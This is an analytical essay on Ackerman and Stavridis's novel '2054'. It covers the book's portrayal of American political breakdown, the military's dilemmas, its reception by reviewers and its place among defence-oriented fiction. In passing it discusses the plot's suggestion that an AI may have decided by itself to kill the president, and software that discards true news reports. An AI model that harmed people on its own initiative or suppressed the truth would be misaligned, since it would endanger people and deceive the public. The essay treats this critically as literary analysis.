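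Stavridis told Tufts Now that the Truthers come from the extremes and are driven more by emotion than ideology, while the Dreamers are what people now consider the political centre. He is a registered independent who believes the time is right for a new party of the centre, and he said the novel explores that idea. If so, it treats the centre harshly, since the centrists are the ones who alter the footage. According to Ackerman's excerpt in WIRED, Castro has rewritten the electoral laws and made states of the District of Columbia, Guam and Puerto Rico, which adds six senators. His opponents joke that he will never be Washington because he can't leave Washington. A growing number of Americans see Senator Shriver, a Truther, as the person who might end one-party rule, which is hardly an extreme position.

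Castro has also deliberately made himself hard to replace. He chose his third vice president, Smith, a former primary school maths teacher, for being forgettable. The last campaign circulated a memo forbidding the phrase "Castro-Smith administration" in favour of the president's name alone. As a result, hardly anyone has heard of Smith when he succeeds Castro, and the country is already quarrelling over whether Castro was a legitimate president.

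### The soldiers and 6 January

American officers swear to defend the Constitution, not the president. That oath gives them little guidance once coups have begun and, as Military.com describes it, people doubt who the legitimate leader is. Ackerman said that members of the armed forces have political beliefs but keep quiet about them, which he compared to *omertà*, the Mafia's code of silence. A civil conflict would force them to choose sides openly. He had read accounts from the American Civil War in which that choice was horrible for people on both sides, and he was sure that nobody in uniform would make it gladly.

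More than a quarter of the US Army's officers resigned to join the Confederacy, which had its own territory. The novel's Dreamers and Truthers live in the same towns and serve in the same units, so a split between them would divide every barracks. Stavridis was proud that the military are not the villains of the book, but it is harder to know whether they would behave so well in reality. In *Book Review*, Votel, who commanded many US troops, puts his trust in individual character. This is encouraging about soldiers but rather alarming about institutions, because it means the law no longer settles what soldiers should do.

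The storming of the Capitol on 6 January 2021 strongly influenced these chapters, although Stavridis said at the Carnegie Council that he could not remember whether he and Ackerman wrote the scenes before or after it. A reader on Goodreads described an insurrection inside the Capitol building and thought the novel was little more than recent headlines moved forward by 33 years.

Ackerman and Stavridis give their insurrectionists better grounds than the crowd of 6 January 2021 had. The Truthers' suspicions are partly correct, because the government did lie about the president's collapse and he had been bending the system to stay in power. The 2021 crowd was acting on a claim of electoral fraud that judges had rejected dozens of times. This difference makes the novel's insurrection easier to sympathise with than the real one. It also makes the book less useful as a warning about 6 January,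 where the trouble was that so many people believed something false.

### What AI has to do with it

Ackerman blames technology for much of the breakdown. He argued at the Carnegie Council that as the line between biology and technology blurs, so does the line between the reality people live in and the one somebody manufactures for them. He told Military.com that a democracy can hardly function without a shared sense of what is real.

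The first half of this is more of an analogy than an argument, since Slake can doctor a video without anyone's body merging with a computer. The second half is closer to right but overstates how much people in a democracy must agree on. Nineteenth-century Americans read fiercely partisan newspapers that agreed on very little, and their democracy mostly worked, with the terrible exception of the Civil War. People can disagree about a great many facts as long as they accept some way of settling the disputes that matter, such as a court, a count of votes or an inquiry that both sides trust. Castro's America no longer has one. The press answers to a cabinet secretary, and the investigation into Castro's death is partisan from the start.

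Stavridis hoped that AI might help here. He told the Carnegie Council that it could check facts and mark the ones that hold up, but he also asked who would write the algorithm and decide what it checks. In his own novel, the Department of Press does both, and its software already sorts true reports from false ones and discards the true ones. A better algorithm would only help Slake suppress true reports faster.

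The crisis could start without AI. If Castro had an ordinary heart attack, Slake would tell the same lie, and Castro's death would expose it in the same way. In 1919, Woodrow Wilson's wife and doctor hid the severity of his stroke from the public for months without AI. The public is also angry before Castro collapses. A flight attendant whose brother died in the war tells Chowdhury that she hopes the president chokes, and the publisher's synopsis mentions mounting violent resistance to his party's grip on power. AI makes the lie quicker to tell and helps it reach more people. Stavridis says that by the end of the book AI is changing how people throughout the country see things, so it contributes more to the crisis as the story goes on.

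If software killed the president of a country with a free press, a vice president the public knew and an upcoming election, the 1963 shooting of John F. Kennedy would be a partial precedent. For most of the time since then, most Americans have told pollsters they believe more than one person was behind his murder. They have argued about it for sixty years, but Lyndon Johnson took the oath of office within about two hours of Kennedy's death.

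## How the book was received

Most reviewers found it believable that the United States could break apart as the novel describes, but they disagreed about the AI and about whether the book was a good thriller.

An unsigned review in Publishers Weekly, a magazine for the book trade, appeared online on 6 December 2023, three months before publication. The reviewer called *2054* a "top-shelf thriller", liked the way the story moves among many characters and countries, and found it "genuinely chilling" as a portrait of a world that does not fully understand its own new technology. The Kirkus Reviews critic, also unsigned, was much cooler and called the novel a "game effort at a tough theme". The critic expected only "the geekiest among us" to get past the prologue, but urged everyone else to turn the page. The more serious complaint was that the threat was "mushier" than in *2034*, where millions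 of lives were plainly at risk, and that the singularity never became convincing.

Both reviewers noticed that neither the characters nor the reader really understands the technology, which one found frightening and the other found vague. Kirkus is more persuasive about the ending, since a mystery can frighten people only while they expect an answer. The reviewer is a little unfair about the prologue, because it is very short and readers who skip it miss the best clue to the murder.

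Mal Warwick on Books gave the novel three stars out of five. Warwick found it suspenseful throughout but wanted to know how the gene editing worked, and he advised reading *2034* first because its technology seemed all too possible. Colonel Mark Jacobsen of the US Air Force was more skeptical of that technology. In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, he adopted another reviewer's phrase, "cyber magic", for the attacks in *2034*, which work perfectly whenever the plot needs them to. The technology in the first book may therefore be no sounder than in the second, but Ackerman and Stavridis could more easily make it believable because readers have all heard of hacking and hardly any have heard of remote gene editing.

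Other readers scored the book much as Warwick did. It averaged 3.29 out of 5 across 176 reviews on StoryGraph, a site where people log and rate books. The sample is small and includes only people who chose to post a review.

Jake Kerridge, who reviews thrillers for the Daily Telegraph, enjoyed it more. In an extract on Penguin's New Zealand site, he calls the novel a satisfying combination of a chilling vision of the future and a "page-turning beach-read". He also thought it told readers more about the present than the future. That is fair, given how much of the politics came from the news. By contrast, the publisher's description on the Portobello Bookshop's site presents Ackerman and Stavridis as authors "who have seen the future".

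### Two readers from the military

Two of the warmest reviews came from men who had served in the military. Mac Caltrider, a former Marine, wrote a first look for the veterans' magazine Coffee or Die on 29 August 2023, more than six months before the book went on sale. He did not mind that Capitol Hill had replaced the South China Sea as the main setting, or that the book had less fighting and more politicking than *2034*. He thought AI drove the plot but that the subject was still how powerful people handle war and politics, which he compared to a dinghy in a hurricane. He called the book a clear-eyed forecast of how a second American civil war might come about, although Ackerman and Stavridis say they are not making a forecast.

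General Joseph Votel reviewed the novel for The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Votel says he reads little fiction and came to this book because of its authors. He was a newly promoted one-star general when he first met Stavridis, on a visit to the headquarters of US Southern Command in Miami, and was stunned by how well Stavridis knew the region. He later ran Business Executives for National Security, which hosted both men to discuss *2034*. Praise from a friend is weak evidence that the novel is good, though it is better evidence of what a senior officer might take away from it.

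Votel drew lessons mostly about people. He worried about lost privacy, disinformation becoming normal and a country too divided to work together, but he found hope in characters who do the right thing. He wrote that the book reminded him that "we are ultimately the masters of our destiny". That lesson is surprising because, in the story, a machine may have decided by itself to kill the president.

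Votel describes the singularity as uncontrollable and irreversible growth in biotechnology and AI, which is close to Vinge's idea, while Publishers Weekly and Kirkus describe a merger of people and machines, which is Kurzweil's. This disagreement among fairly careful readers about what the danger was supports Kirkus's criticism that the singularity doesn't come through.

### The blurbs

Almost all the quotations on Penguin Random House's American page are enthusiastic, but some are weaker evidence of the book's reception than they look. The New Scientist quotation is mostly a plot summary, followed by the remark that this "sounds thrilling and provocative". That wording suggests the reviewer had not finished the book, and the line almost certainly comes from a preview of forthcoming titles. New Scientist is the only science magazine quoted on the page, so its opinion of the gene editing would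 have been useful.

The Financial Times reviewer, who seems to have finished the novel, found it enjoyable, intelligent and "frighteningly plausible". Simon Sebag Montefiore called it "totally plausible". He is a historian of Stalin and the Romanovs, so he is better qualified to judge what happens to a country when its ruler dies suddenly than the science of heart cells. Booklist, another trade magazine, liked the book as a techno-thriller about the self-destructive side of human ingenuity. Michael Hainey of AirMail compared it to Michael Crichton and Tom Clancy. Only Crichton, who had trained as a doctor, regularly stopped the story to explain the science.

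The grandest quotation, on Penguin's British page, comes from the novelist Hari Kunzru in the New York Times and refers to "sublime awe" at the complexity of global networks. Kunzru was describing "this kind of fiction" in general. After an ellipsis, the quotation describes *2034* and *2054* more plainly as tales of the near future. The Portobello Bookshop prints only the first sentence, which makes it look like a verdict on the novel.

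The words very probably come from an essay in which Kunzru named a genre, the apocalyptic systems thriller. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes the essay at length in Programmable Mutter's *The Apocalyptic Systems Thriller as a non-fiction genre*. These books cut between distant people and places as if some competent authority were logging them all, which lets the reader see a crisis too large for any one character to see. Kunzru traces the form partly to the scenarios companies write to test their plans against several possible futures. He thinks the chases and explosions only work if the author seems to know how the world really works. He considers Kim Stanley Robinson's climate change novel *The Ministry for the Future* the standard for the genre.

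*2054* fits the description well, down to the chapter headings, which give a time and a place. It also partly passes Kunzru's test. Stavridis, an admiral who commanded NATO, and Ackerman, a Marine who has worked in the White House, know how officials talk when something has gone wrong. They do not have the same authority on biology or AI, and Warwick and the Kirkus reviewer stopped believing them on those subjects.

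Farrell also describes a difficulty that Ackerman and Stavridis may have faced, although he does not discuss their book. A techno-thriller reassures its readers that somebody is in charge and can act. Farrell quotes the writer Bruce Sterling, who defined the genre as "a science fiction novel with the president in it". A story about vast systems tends to show instead that individual choices count for little. *2054* loses its president at the start and suggests that an intelligence has already surveyed every outcome, but according to Votel, people of good character settle matters in the end. It is hard to build up a threat that no individual could stop and then have a few individuals deal with it, which may be why the Kirkus reviewer felt let down.

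Penguin Random House's Canadian page calls Ackerman the New York Times bestselling author of seven novels, naming *2054* first, but this does not show that *2054* was a New York Times bestseller. *2034* was one, and publishers routinely attach the phrase to everything by an author who has had one bestseller. Stavridis's estimate of his readership was also for *2034*.

### What influence it has had

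On 20 October 2026 the Institute for Future Conflict, part of the US Air Force Academy, published a reading list of eight novels, with the three in Ackerman and Stavridis's trilogy at the top. Matt Gallagher, a novelist and the institute's writer in residence, compiled the list. In the institute's *Imagine and Adapt* (2026), he calls the trilogy the "gold standard of the genre" and praises its use of everyday characters, though the cast also includes a billionaire, a senator and the White House chief of staff.

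Gallagher notes at the end of his list that the views are his own, not the Air Force's. His entry on the trilogy does not mention AI, though the entries on some of the other books do. He says that N. K. Jemisin's *Emergency Skin*, an assigned reading that raises questions about relying too much on AI, and Mick Ryan's *White Sun War*, about an invasion of Taiwan, are regular favourites with his cadets. He does not say whether they have enjoyed *2054*. The list shows that one well-placed writer thinks officers should read the trilogy, but it does not show whether any officers have read it.

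Some armed forces go further and pay for fiction. P. W. Singer, a defence strategist, and August Cole, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, write what they call "useful fiction" for them, which uses research-based stories to teach readers about a real technology or trend. *Stories from Tomorrow* (Singer and Cole, 2021) contains eight such stories, written for the British Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Singer and Cole name NATO, US Special Operations Command and the Australian Defence College among the bodies that have commissioned similar work. Singer's *Useful Fiction* lists a story for Special Operations Command from as recently as June 2026.

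The first of the British stories illustrates the method. It opens with a background page on what quantum computers might do to encryption, navigation and radar. Then a retired Royal Marine describes, over a beer in 2039, how an enemy with quantum computers broke into every NATO network and routed the landing force. Sailors who still used binoculars and signal flags got the survivors off the beach. The background page includes a warning that the first nation to gain such a capability would have an edge unlike any in history, which is essentially Ackerman's argument about the singularity. But a scientist who doubts the British story can go back to that page and say which step is wrong, while *2054* has no such page to check.

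Ackerman and Stavridis wrote a commercial novel for Penguin rather than for a ministry, so they could portray the government as lying, which few governments would pay for. *The National Security Novel* (2025), an article in the journal Critical Inquiry, describes useful fiction, the kind governments do commission, as part of the "securitization" of literature. In this process, it argues, novels become an instrument of national security and work on readers through their emotions. In their preface, Singer and Cole openly argue, partly from a shaky notion about the left and right sides of the brain, that a reader who feels something is more likely to act.

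Jacobsen's worry applies to commercial novels too. He points out that authors who want to influence policy can always say "It's just fiction" when they get something badly wrong. He thinks readers should examine a novel's theories as strictly as a policy paper's, because fiction "smuggles in assumptions". He was writing about *2034* and two other novels of war with China. In *2054*, the assumption to look out for is that the first country to reach the singularity will have won. An officer caught up in the mystery of who killed the president could easily absorb it.

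Fiction sometimes changes policy, and its influence can be shown. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether such a thing could really happen. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than that, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

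Singer and Cole make weaker but still specific claims for their own novel, *Ghost Fleet* (2015), in which China's new rulers occupy Hawaii. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military*, they credit it with prompting three government investigations, changes in military training and a $3.6 billion programme of uncrewed ships that bears its name. Officials can name a programme after a novel without having got the idea from it, but Jacobsen does confirm that many commanders told their subordinates to read the book.

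None of the reviewers and admirers cited here credits *2054* with changing a law, a budget or a plan.

### The authors in 2026

Ackerman and Stavridis also claimed no such effect when they returned to NPR in May 2026 to discuss *2084*. In NPR's *In '2084,' authors fictionalize global threats as a real world warning* (2026), AI comes up only when the host, Mary Louise Kelly, reminds listeners what the second book was about. They talked instead about storms, migration and shifting alliances. Kelly saved their thoughts on the future of warfare for a podcast, so they may have said more there. In the new novel, the United States and China have become allies by 2084, though Stavridis had earlier said that America must win the race for AI.

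Ackerman described all three books as speculation about the worst that could happen if people are not "awake and aware". When Kelly suggested that the worst case already seemed to be arriving with climate change, Ackerman responded by restating the trilogy's purpose. Kelly could fairly have asked the same about AI. Stavridis called the novels "warning flags" and said they were not about the end of the world.

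Ackerman and Stavridis both said they had finished the trilogy more optimistic about America than when they began it. Stavridis joked that as a Greek American he was required to be. A few minutes earlier, he had said it was not impossible to imagine California and Oregon as a separate entity, with Florida on its own and Texas very likely on its own too. He illustrated his hopes with the last scene of *2084*, in which a vineyard is planted with cuttings from Santorini.
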